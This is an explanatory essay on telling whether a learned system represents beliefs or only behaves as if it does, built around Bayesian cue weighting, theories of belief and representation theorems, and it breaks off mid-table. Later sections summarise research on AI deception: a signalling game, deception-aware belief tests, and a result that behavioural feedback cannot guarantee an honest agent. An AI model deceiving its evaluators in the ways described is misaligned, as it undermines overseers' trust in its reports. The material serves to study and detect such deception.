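# How to tell whether a learned system represents its beliefs or only acts as if it does

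## The problem: two systems that behave alike and differ inside

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, who assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, revises those probabilities when evidence arrives, and then picks the response with the best expected result. The theory began as a standard for how one ought to reason, but over the past few decades cognitive scientists have also used it to describe what people and some animals actually do. The description often fits well. *Bayesian models of the mind* surveys examples ranging from judging the speed of a moving object to steering the hand during a reach.

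When a person, an animal or a trained network responds like the ideal reasoner, it may have an internal state that works as a belief, with a degree of confidence, and use that state to choose. Or it may only have learned good responses. A small task shows why it is hard to tell which.

### A target hidden on a line

An experimenter hides a target along a horizontal line. The hiding places cluster around one spot, and after enough rounds a player learns where that spot is and how far the target tends to stray from it. In each round, the player sees a cue that roughly marks the target's position, sometimes too far left and sometimes too far right. The player points to a place on the line, and the experimenter reveals the target.

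Psychologists run versions of this task in the laboratory. In one, from *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020), the player slides a net along the screen to catch the target, an octopus. The cue is a cloud of eight dots, the octopus's "tentacles", scattered around its true position.

The *prior* is the probabilities a player gives to the target's possible positions before the cue appears. Here it is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the usual place. The *likelihood* is how probable the cue is under each possible target position. If the target is at one end of the line, a mark at the other end is very improbable when the cue is precise and much less improbable when it is imprecise. The ideal reasoner combines the prior and likelihood by Bayes' rule to get the *posterior*, the probabilities the player should hold after seeing the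 cue.

Probabilities alone don't determine where to point. The player also needs a *cost function*, which gives how bad each response is for each position of the target. (A utility function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) Mamassian, Landy and Maloney (2002), in *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Perception*, show that the best response can change while the observer's beliefs stay the same. In their example, a demon makes an observer guess an angle. If the demon goes away whenever the guess falls within five degrees, the observer should name roughly the most probable angle. If the demon instead charges the square of the error in dollars, the observer should name the mean of the posterior, which in their example is a noticeably smaller angle.

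The last term is the *policy*, the mapping from inputs to responses, whatever produces it. In the hidden-target task, a policy specifies where to point for each kind of cue at each position where it can fall. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, call this mapping the decision function and remark that it has to stand in for "all of perceptual and cognitive processing".

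### The best response

For bell curves and squared error, the ideal policy takes only a few lines to derive. Put the zero of the line at the usual place. Write t for the target's position and x for the cue's, P for the variance of the prior (its standard deviation, or SD, squared) and C for the variance of the cue. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, so the posterior probability of a position t is proportional to

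exp(−t² / 2P) × exp(−(x − t)² / 2C)

Multiplying the exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum is a quadratic in t. Completing the square turns it into

−(t − wx)² / 2V, plus a term that does not contain t,

where w = P / (P + C) and V = PC / (P + C).

That is the exponent of another bell curve, with mean wx and variance V. Now bring in the cost. If the player points to a place a, the expected squared error is (a − wx)² + V. No response can reduce V, and the first part vanishes when a equals wx. So the best response is the cue's position multiplied by

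**w = prior variance / (prior variance + cue variance)**

This number, w, is the *cue weight*. If the zero is elsewhere on the line, the best response is a weighted average, w times the cue's position plus (1 − w) times the usual place. A weight of 1 means the player follows the cue and ignores experience, and a weight of 0 means the reverse.

Suppose the prior has an SD of 2 cm, and so a variance of 4. A sharp cue with an SD of 1 cm has a variance of 1, so the weight on the cue is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A blurred cue with an SD of 2 cm has a variance of 4, so the weight is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. If the cue lands 5 cm to the right of the usual place, the ideal player points 4 cm to the right when the cue is sharp and 2.5 cm when it is blurred. The posterior SD is about 0.9 cm after the sharp cue and 1.4 cm after the blurred one. The ideal player therefore has more reason to be confident after the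 sharp cue, but a single pointing movement doesn't show this.

The same formula applies to the octopus task, except that the cue variance is the variance of the dots divided by their number, because averaging several dots makes the cue more precise. Kiryakova and colleagues estimate the weight each participant actually gives the cue, without asking them anything, by plotting responses against the centre of the dot cloud and taking the slope of the best-fitting line.

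### Two ways to arrive at 0.8 and 0.5

Suppose two players have both practised for a long time with the sharp cue and the blurred cue. The experimenter measures their weights and finds that both players have a weight of 0.8 for the sharp cue and 0.5 for the blurred cue.

One of them, the combiner, has kept a record of how widely the targets scatter and a separate record of how far each kind of cue tends to miss. When a cue appears, she combines the two records to get a weight, then points. She need not know any algebra or even realize she is doing this. Mamassian and colleagues stress that the observer in such models need not be aware of the prior knowledge.

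The other player has a *look-up policy*, which is learned case by case from feedback and has no separate record of prior, likelihood or cost. He keeps one number for the sharp cue and one for the blurred cue, and multiplies the cue's position by whichever applies. At first both numbers are 1, so he points straight at the cue. Each time the experimenter reveals the target, the player lowers the number he just used a little if he pointed too far out in the cue's direction, or raises it a little if he fell short. The corrections are larger when the miss was larger and when the cue was farther out. In symbols, he adds a small multiple of x(t − wx) to w, where w is the number he used, x is the cue's position and t is the target's position.

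Where does this end? The number stops drifting when the corrections average out to zero, which happens when w equals the average of xt divided by the average of x². The cue is the target's position plus an independent error, so the average of xt is the prior variance P, and the average of x² is P + C. The look-up player settles at P / (P + C), which is exactly the cue weight of the ideal reasoner. He has never estimated P or C. (If the zero of the line were not at the usual place he would also need a fixed offset for each cue, and he could learn that in the same way.)

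The *as-if claim* is that a system behaves as a reasoner with certain beliefs would, whatever happens inside it. This is true of both players. The *process claim* is that the system contains states that stand for those beliefs and uses them to produce its behaviour. This is true of the combiner but not of the look-up player.

The measurements so far fit both players equally well. The two have the same policy for these two cues, so they point to the same place wherever either cue lands, and a thousand more trials would only make the measurements of 0.8 and 0.5 more precise. Slow learning doesn't identify the look-up player either, because the combiner also has to see many targets before she can estimate their scatter well. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021) makes the general point that the best action is mathematically a function of the observations, and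 a system can compute that function directly without ever forming a posterior.

A player can also act on beliefs about the target and still do worse than one who has none. Suppose the combiner has wrongly concluded that the targets scatter with an SD of 1 cm when the true figure is 2. Her weight for the sharp cue is then 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and her average squared error rises from 0.8 to 1.25. The look-up player now beats her, though only she has beliefs about the target and acts on them. Maloney and Zhang call players like her "imperfectly optimal observers". The as-if claim still fits her too, provided one attributes to her the belief she actually has, because the claim requires *certain* beliefs, which don't have to be true.

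Real systems may be less clear-cut than these two players. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, imagine someone who knows that cars on a certain road usually do 20 mph and corrects each reading of a car's speed towards that figure, correcting more when the reading is less trustworthy. This person has some notion of uncertainty, which the look-up player lacks, but might be using a rule of thumb that was not derived from probability. For a suitable choice of prior and measurement error, that rule is identical to the Bayesian formula. Evidence that a system keeps track of uncertainty can therefore fall short of showing that it reasons with probabilities.

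### Which systems the question covers

Here, a learned system is anything whose policy is shaped by experience, such as a person who has played the octopus game for an hour, a monkey that has worked for juice over many sessions, or an artificial neural network. An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable numerical connections, which training changes slightly with each example to lower an error score. Lippl and colleagues want their account of probabilistic representation to apply to all of these systems and to single populations of neurons.

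Training a network is much like what the look-up player does, but with far more numbers. The trained network does not have to end up with a look-up policy, because how a system learns does not determine what it ends up with, whether it is a network or a person. If keeping track of the scatter of the targets and the reliability of the cue is a good way to get a low error, the small adjustments made in training may build internal quantities that do so.

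Asking the system doesn't settle the question either. A person may have no access to the process that guided their hand, and an animal cannot answer. A language model can state how sure it is, but that statement is another response to an input, and so part of the policy that needs explaining. Philosophers disagree over whether having a belief requires any particular inner state. The process claim is narrower and concerns only whether certain states exist and what they do.

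### Why it matters which one you have

The difference between the two players matters once the game changes, so anyone who relies on a learned system outside the conditions of its training is making an assumption about which kind it is. Suppose the penalty for pointing too far to the right rises sharply. The combiner can keep her posterior and aim further left, shifting more after a blurred cue than after a sharp one because she has reason to be less sure. The look-up player's two numbers suit the old penalties, and he can't work out new ones from them, so he will make mistakes until he has relearned. A cue with a new reliability would also force him to relearn, while she could adjust to it. Koblinger and colleagues give the example of someone who is looking for a bicycle at a crowded station and finds a car blocking the way to the right. A searcher with a posterior over the bicycle's location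 can keep using it and change only the route. Such a searcher, they note, can also combine a glimpse with a memory, look next wherever would remove the most doubt, and learn something even when no one reveals where the bicycle was.

The two players also differ in whether an investigator could read their uncertainty from their internal states. In the combiner, some state of the brain (or of the network) differs between an SD of 0.9 cm and one of 1.4 cm. An investigator with the right instruments might find that state and learn how unsure she is before she moves. This would be useful to a neuroscientist, and to an engineer who wants a warning before a machine acts on a guess. The look-up player has no such state. An investigator could still find a signal for which kind of cue is on the screen and, because blurred cues go with larger errors, could easily mistake that signal for doubt.

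### Where the question comes from

The problem took this form in the psychology of perception in the 2000s. Vision scientists had long used ideal observers as benchmarks. They worked out the best performance that the available information allows, then measured how close people came to it. This use of the mathematics assumes nothing about what goes on in the head. By the middle of the decade, many researchers wanted to go further. *The Bayesian brain* (2004) moved from the growing evidence that human perceptual judgements are close to optimal to what it called the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. This was a move from an as-if claim to a process claim.

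In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) asked what could justify the step from near-ideal performance to a claim about the underlying process. They noted that it was unclear which experiments would test a process claim, or even whether the claim meant anything definite. They considered the usual test, comparing people with the ideal, necessary but weak, because a mechanism that bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can also come close to ideal performance. Maloney and Zhang made the same point a year later.

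Philosophers of cognitive science draw a similar distinction between "black-box" models, which relate a system's inputs to its outputs, and "mechanistic" models, which make claims about the neural machinery in between. Williams and Drayson warn against confusing this distinction with the older dispute between realists, who take a theory to describe what is really there, and instrumentalists, who treat it as a useful device. They think one can be a realist or an instrumentalist about either kind of model. The question is still open for human observers, and *Are we really Bayesian?* considers the possibility that people's apparent ability to apply old knowledge to new situations is an illusion, produced by brains that evolution has long adapted to their surroundings.

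## Whether belief requires any particular inner structure

A system might still have beliefs even if the process claim is false of it, depending on what a belief is. Under some philosophical theories, the look-up player in the hidden-target game could have beliefs about the target if he behaved in the right way across enough situations, but under others he could not, however well he played.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

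Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in a way that makes good sense on the assumption that one has them. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this view, bases it on a method of prediction he calls the *intentional stance*. The method is to treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expect her to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts well across many situations is a believer.

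This can sound like the view that beliefs are a useful fiction. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that there are strictly speaking no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, later defended what he called a mild realism. He compares a belief to a centre of gravity, which nobody could find by taking an object apart but which is useful in physics. He contrasts this with a point that is not useful, the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

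Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, even if nobody ever finds that description. Take a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, while sending the rule takes far fewer. If some dots are wrong, one can send the rule with a list of exceptions. As the errors multiply, the list grows until sending it with the rule takes as many bits as sending every dot.

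The same test applies to the hidden-target game. With two cues, a player's behaviour comes down to two weights, 0.8 and 0.5. A description in terms of beliefs is no shorter, because it also takes two numbers, the ratio of each cue's variance to the prior variance. Suppose instead that there are ten kinds of cue and ten amounts of scatter, and the player has the ideal weight for every combination. A plain list contains 100 weights, but the formula from the previous section generates them all from nineteen numbers (ten cue variances and ten prior variances, less one because only ratios matter). The pattern that would make the player a believer shows up only over a wide range of conditions. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* similarly proposes that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only where it unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unconnected, a condition that thermostats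 fail.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a person believes a claim if she is inclined to do what would generally get her what she wants, supposing that the claim and the rest of her beliefs were true. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also counts tendencies to think and feel in certain ways. Someone with only some of the usual tendencies is a borderline case, such as Schwitzgebel's example of a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is regularly surprised when a black student says something clever. On this view, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether she believes what she argues for, and the same could be true of a player who handles some changes to the game and not others.

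### Belief as an inner state

For representationalists, believing that the target is usually near the middle means having an inner state with that content and with causal effects. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the conditions that Jerry Fodor set in 1987. The states must be capable of being true or false, they must have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. One such generalization is that a person who wants coffee and thinks the café is open will tend to go there, and for Fodor, those two states cause her to go.

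In *Against Dispositionalism*, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum (2018) use cognitive science to defend a view of this kind. They argue that a theory of belief should cover how people acquire, store and change their beliefs, and that the regularities psychologists find in these processes concern structured inner representations. For example, there is evidence that people accept a claim as they take it in and need further effort to reject it, so distracted people end up believing things they were told were false. A list of what a person would do in various situations describes the result of such a process without explaining it.

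The process claim requires much the same thing as Fodor's first two conditions. A representationalist will therefore count the difference between the combiner and the look-up player as a difference in belief. An interpretationist will want to know how else the two behave.

### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine meant to show that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's lines are all sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and again prints the next line. For an hour it would pass as an intelligent partner. Block thought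 it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. His argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to belief.

Block's machine is a harder case than the look-up player because it has an entry for anything the judge might try. The player has entries for only two cues, so a third would expose him.

Dennett and others have replied that no such machine could exist. If the judge had only ten remarks to choose from at each of 100 turns, the list would need 10^100 branches, and the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Anything that does talk sensibly for an hour must therefore generate its replies in a way that needs less storage. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable.

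Both seem right about their own question. As a claim about evidence, though, the argument from size depends on the size of the task. It has no force in the hidden-target game with two cues, where the whole table has two entries, and it gets stronger with each condition an experimenter adds.

Interpretationists can also accept that Block's machine would have beliefs. Or they can adopt what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following William Child, call supplemented interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough only if some background condition also holds. The condition could be a ban on stored lists, but that is a condition on the inside of the system, so anyone who adopts it concedes that inner structure matters a little. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, expects many people to find Dennett's position too dependent on the interpreter, and asks whether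 there are good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent. A better explanation of each reply from Block's machine is that it came next on the list. On Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, a machine with no tendencies to think or feel anything could be at most a borderline believer.

### The same dispute about Bayesian models

Philosophers of science have had a parallel argument over the Bayesian models introduced in the previous section. In *Bayes in the Brain* (2012), Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argue that a good fit between a Bayesian model and people's judgements shows only that people behave as the model predicts. To explain the behaviour by a mechanism, a scientist would have to say which parts of the brain correspond to the prior, the likelihood and their combination, and show that those parts interact as the model requires. Colombo and Seriès thought the evidence for any such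 mapping was too weak, so they took the instrumentalist view that the models were best treated as tools for organizing data and making predictions.

Michael Rescorla (2020) defends realism in *A Realist Perspective on Bayesian Cognitive Science*. A theory's explanatory success is normally some reason to think it approximately true, and he sees no ground for treating Bayesian psychology differently. Realism can also explain why a change learned in one task carries over to another. People judge whether a shaded shape is a bump or a dent partly by assuming that light comes from above. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) let people touch the shapes while looking at them, and arranged what they felt to fit a light source in a slightly different position. Their visual judgements shifted to match, as did their judgements in a different task they had not trained on. If both tasks use one stored assumption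 about the light, a change in that assumption explains both shifts. An instrumentalist can note that the same altered prior fits both sets of data but can't explain why.

A close fit alone gives the realist little support, since the look-up player fits just as closely. But the way he learns gives no reason to expect a change in one task to appear in another. Such carry-over is better evidence for Rescorla's position, though it doesn't answer Colombo and Seriès's question about the brain.

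### Applying the theories to AI

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on nearly all of these theories some AI systems already have beliefs. Their examples are *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with text files recording what the agent has observed, wants and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans. An interpreter could hardly make sense of those conversations without mentioning the party, and the agent had the tendencies to act that a narrow dispositionalist looks for. They think Fodor's conditions are met too, with English as the language of thought, because the sentences in the memory file can be true or false and they shape what the agent does.

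They allow that anyone who, like Schwitzgebel, includes conscious experience in their account of belief might call the agents borderline cases, and that anyone who defines belief by its role in human cognition in particular might deny that the agents have beliefs at all. The representationalist part of the argument relies on a text file that programmers added to serve as a memory, so it doesn't show that a language model without such a file has anything inside it that works the same way.

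In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist idea on language models. They asked whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to 16 questions about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, with the stakes worded in different ways. A model might be told to act if the probability is above 20%, that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it is betting one point to win four. An agent that maximizes its expected score would make the same decision under all three wordings.

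A number with no restrictions could encode any behaviour, so Smolin and Wilder required that a higher degree of belief always make the matching decision more likely. For the most capable models, the number they inferred from one group of answers ordered the cases correctly on the remaining questions about 80 to 95% of the time. Predictions for the best models stayed accurate even for a wording of the stakes, or a whole subject area, that was not used to fit the method. Predictions were worse for weaker models, whose threshold of certainty for the same decision was often higher when it was worded as a bet. These results strongly support an as-if claim, over a much wider range of conditions than two cues. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief also requires a particular kind of internal state.

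Research on deception also needs a definition of belief, because deceiving someone means giving them a false belief. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, defined belief purely in terms of behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes this definition as replacing belief with *acceptance*. An agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition is false. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour cannot show what it believes.

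*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees that move decides whether to attack. The opponent scores a point for attacking a weak signaller or for leaving a strong one alone. The signaller does best by always defending, even when it is weak, and the opponent does best by attacking only if it sees a retreat. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent does not attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

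The game also shows that acceptance leaves out degrees of confidence. Since the signaller always defends, seeing it defend is no evidence about its strength, and an ideal reasoner would still put the probability of strength at 0.9. But the opponent would hold back at any probability above one half, so the definition doesn't distinguish an opponent that is 51% sure from one that is 99% sure. This makes it a poor tool for finding out whether a system represents its own uncertainty. A table with three entries would also satisfy the definition (hold back after a defence, hold back after observing strength, attack after observing weakness). This isn't an objection to the definition in its own setting, where the aim was to identify deception without having to settle what goes on inside the system.

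In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief require no inner representation. They look for one anyway because behaviour gave them little evidence, since nobody can pay a language model for a good bet, and because every number inside the network can be inspected. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken the first reason for newer models. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like, each of which is a matter of degree.

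*Accuracy* means that the state mostly marks true claims as true, on subjects the model should know about. If it marked "Paris is the capital of France" as false, it could hardly help explain why the model is good at geography. Researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts, which have other things in common, such as being easy to verify online. A state that appears accurate might be tracking one of those properties instead of truth.

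*Coherence* means that the markings fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true should also mark "Proust was French and Paris is in France" as true, and should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. We can check this even where nobody knows the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the two claims should get opposite markings. Coherence alone doesn't show that the markings track truth, because what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as what is true.

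*Uniformity* means that one method of reading a model's internal state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that kept track of truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but a method learned from its beliefs about cities couldn't be used to read its beliefs about anything else.

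*Use* means that the model relies on the state to decide what to write. Suppose it is raining and a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence of use. The test is complicated because what a belief leads to also depends on what else the system is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one, but would write something quite different.

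### What each side would accept as evidence

An interpretationist will accept that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour often enough and in enough different situations. A dispositionalist wants to know the system's tendencies, which for Schwitzgebel include some that no test of outward behaviour measures directly. Neither needs to find a representation, though both could treat one as evidence of what the system would do next.

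A representationalist needs evidence that a system's internal states contain the relevant information and that the system uses it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three kinds of information: what is recoverable from a system's internal states, what shapes its conclusions, and what shapes its assessment of its own reasoning. Decoding uncertainty from a network shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it takes an intervention, as in the umbrella example. A system's report of its own confidence may also draw on less information than the system uses.

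Belief is still hard to measure when it is defined by behaviour rather than inner structure. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) explicitly take a behaviourist approach and measure belief by question and answer. They ask a language model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings, and check that the answers are consistent. They acknowledge that consistency on these questions may not carry over to other contexts. But if a belief is a disposition, it includes how the model would behave in those other contexts. Stalnaker's definition and Ward's notion of acceptance both depend on what an agent would do in circumstances that may never have arisen.

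Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, build this into their definition of an agent, which specifies a policy for every way its surroundings might change. They prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent that reports what it thinks is true and one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as true can behave identically throughout training. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. A program that only repeated the station's wind reading would look just as good as one that worked out how windy it was, until the instrument jammed and showed no wind in a gale.

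## What mathematics says behaviour can and cannot settle

Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proved several theorems about how much a system's behaviour can reveal about what produces it. When a system performs one task under fixed conditions, its behaviour reveals very little, because a Bayesian description fits almost anything it might do. Behaviour across many goals and conditions reveals more, sometimes enough for an outsider to reconstruct facts about the world that the system must have learned.

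### Wald's theorem

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem: under certain conditions, any policy that no other policy dominates is the best policy for a reasoner with some prior.

In a simplified version of the hidden-target game, for example, the target is on the left or the right, and the cue points to the correct side 80% of the time. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. We can then describe each policy by two numbers, its error rates when the target is on the left and when it is on the right. Following the cue gives 0.2 and 0.2. Always guessing left gives 0 and 1. Guessing the opposite of the cue gives 0.8 and 0.8, so following the cue dominates it.

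No policy dominates always guessing left, because every other policy is sometimes wrong when the target is on the left. By the theorem, there must then be a prior that makes always guessing left optimal. Someone who assigns probability p to the left expects to be wrong 1 − p of the time if she always guesses left and 0.2 of the time if she follows the cue, so she should ignore the cue whenever p is above 0.8. A player who has never noticed the cue, or a machine with its lever stuck on the left, would behave in exactly the same way.

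The general proof is geometric. With a finite number of states, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in each state. If players may pick between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents, since a mixture of two policies lies on the straight line between them. An undominated policy sits on the lower edge of this region, where a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two states) can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives each state a non-negative weight, and no policy has a lower weighted loss than the undominated one. Once scaled to add up to one, the weights are a prior.

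In the simple case, the theorem requires a finite number of states, a fixed likelihood and cost function, and permission to randomize. With infinitely many states, it needs further technical conditions, and some undominated policies are only limits of ideal ones. For example, if the target in the original game can be anywhere on an infinite line, pointing straight at the cue is such a policy. The ideal cue weight P / (P + C) approaches 1 as the prior variance P grows, but it stays below 1 for any finite P.

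Wald's theorem excludes guessing the opposite of the cue, because no prior makes that strategy ideal. But this holds only because the likelihood is fixed. If we can also choose what the player believes about the cue, we can suppose she thinks it points the wrong way 80% of the time, and then she should guess the opposite.

### Losses that double as probabilities

Most learning algorithms work by minimizing a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the current answers are. Lippl and colleagues give a recipe for turning almost any loss into a probability. Take the loss l and compute exp(−l), so that low losses become high values. If these values have a finite total, dividing by the total gives a probability distribution, and whatever minimizes the loss also maximizes the probability. Squared error becomes a bell curve. Absolute error becomes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and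 fatter tails. The total is finite if the loss grows fast enough, roughly speaking faster than the logarithm of the error, as the usual losses do. (The total also has to be the same for every estimate, which it is when the loss depends only on the size of the error.)

The same recipe turns a penalty into a prior. Engineers often add a penalty for large parameters to a network's loss to reduce overfitting. A penalty of kθ² on each parameter θ contributes a factor of exp(−kθ²), which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/(2k). A penalty on absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior.

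In the hidden-target game, a player might try to stay close to the cue without straying too far from the usual place by choosing the position t that minimises (x − t)² + kt², where x is the position of the cue. The minimum is at t = x / (1 + k), so he multiplies the cue's position by 0.8 when k = 0.25 and by 0.5 when k = 1. These are the ideal weights for the sharp and the blurred cue, respectively. He could have found both values of k by trial and error, without thinking about probability.

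Looking inside a learned system might not show whether it represents its beliefs. Lippl and colleagues point out that even someone who could follow every step of a computation might be unable to tell whether a quantity was the slope of a loss or the slope of a log posterior, because the two differ only in sign.

### A rule of thumb that is exactly Bayesian

Lippl and colleagues also write out the rule of thumb from their example of judging a car's speed:

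estimate = a / (1 + a) × usual speed + 1 / (1 + a) × reading

Here *a* is a positive number that gets larger as the reading gets less trustworthy. Suppose cars usually do 20 mph and the reading is 30 mph. On a clear day *a* might be 0.25, which gives an estimate of 28 mph, and in fog it might be 4, which gives 22 mph.

The rule contains no distributions and doesn't use Bayes' theorem. But with a prior variance of 1 and a measurement variance of a, the formula for the cue weight gives the reading a weight of exactly 1 / (1 + a). A prior variance of 25 and a measurement variance of 25a give the same weight, because only the ratio matters.

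A worse rule would also be ideal for a Bayesian with different beliefs. Any cue weight w strictly between 0 and 1 is ideal for someone who believes that the prior variance is P and the variance of the cue is P(1 − w) / w. Suppose a player gives the sharp cue a weight of 0.3 and the blurred cue a weight of 0.9, which is the wrong way round. If she correctly believes that the prior variance is 4, her weights are ideal if she also believes that the sharp cue has an SD of about 3.1 cm and the blurred cue has an SD of about 0.7 cm.

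Lippl and colleagues call this problem *model indeterminacy*. Almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some generative model (the system's assumptions about how the world produces the evidence it receives) and cost function. Letting the cost function vary makes the problem worse, because different pairs of priors and cost functions can have the same optimal policy.

This makes an as-if claim very easy to make unless something limits the beliefs one may attribute. An obvious limit, allowing only true beliefs, would exclude the backwards player, but Lippl and colleagues reject it as a definition because statisticians who analyse data with models they know to be wrong are still considered to be using probability.

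### Beliefs from preferences

Another tradition tries to derive beliefs from choices. If someone would rather win a prize when the target is on the left than win it when a fair coin lands heads, she seems to think the target is probably on the left. With enough such choices, one might hope to measure all her beliefs and desires.

Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 is the best-known result of this kind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the general form. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities apart from the choice of a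 zero point and a unit.

The theorem picks out a single set of probabilities, and so avoids model indeterminacy, only if we assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, argued that without this assumption the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. For example, if the theorem gives someone a probability of ½ for heads and ½ for tails, we could instead describe her as believing each to degree ¼, the square of ½, and weighting each outcome by the square root of her degree of belief. She would make the same choices, but her degrees of belief in heads and tails would add up to only ½.

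*Realism and representations in decision theory* uses Zynda's example to work out when two such descriptions attribute the same psychology in different units, and when they attribute different psychologies. The answer may not matter much for the process claim, since an internal state that tracks the square of a probability also tracks the probability.

Meacham and Weisberg's more damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't show that the agent has any of the beliefs it assigns. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who meets all the theorem's conditions. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now thinks a certain action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still chooses to keep her safe. The theorem still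 assigns him the beliefs he had before the blow.

Meacham and Weisberg answer that anyone who says a mind's beliefs can't change while its behaviour stays the same is adding a claim about psychology that the theorem doesn't supply. An interpretationist would accept that claim and conclude that Holmes's beliefs didn't change, because his behaviour didn't. The story will mainly persuade people who already think of belief as an inner state.

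Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments in which people's preferences reliably violate transitivity and other conditions that Savage's theorem requires. The theorem gives no probabilities for such people.

### Two causal models behind one record

All of this applies to a fixed task. Changing the task should help distinguish the combiner from the look-up player, since they respond differently when the game changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer could predict an agent's choices under new conditions from its behaviour under the old ones.

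The assumptions favour the observer. The agent behaves as if guided by a *causal model*, a set of assumptions about what influences what, and does whatever is best according to that model. Under the old conditions, the model is right about the effects of every decision the agent could make. The observer knows the probabilities of all the recorded outcomes and what the agent is trying to achieve.

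In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. A patient's outcome depends on the treatment, their blood pressure and a trait that nobody records. There are five equally common types of patient. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone who takes it good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type according to two causal models.

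| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug, in both models | What works with the drug, first model | What works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

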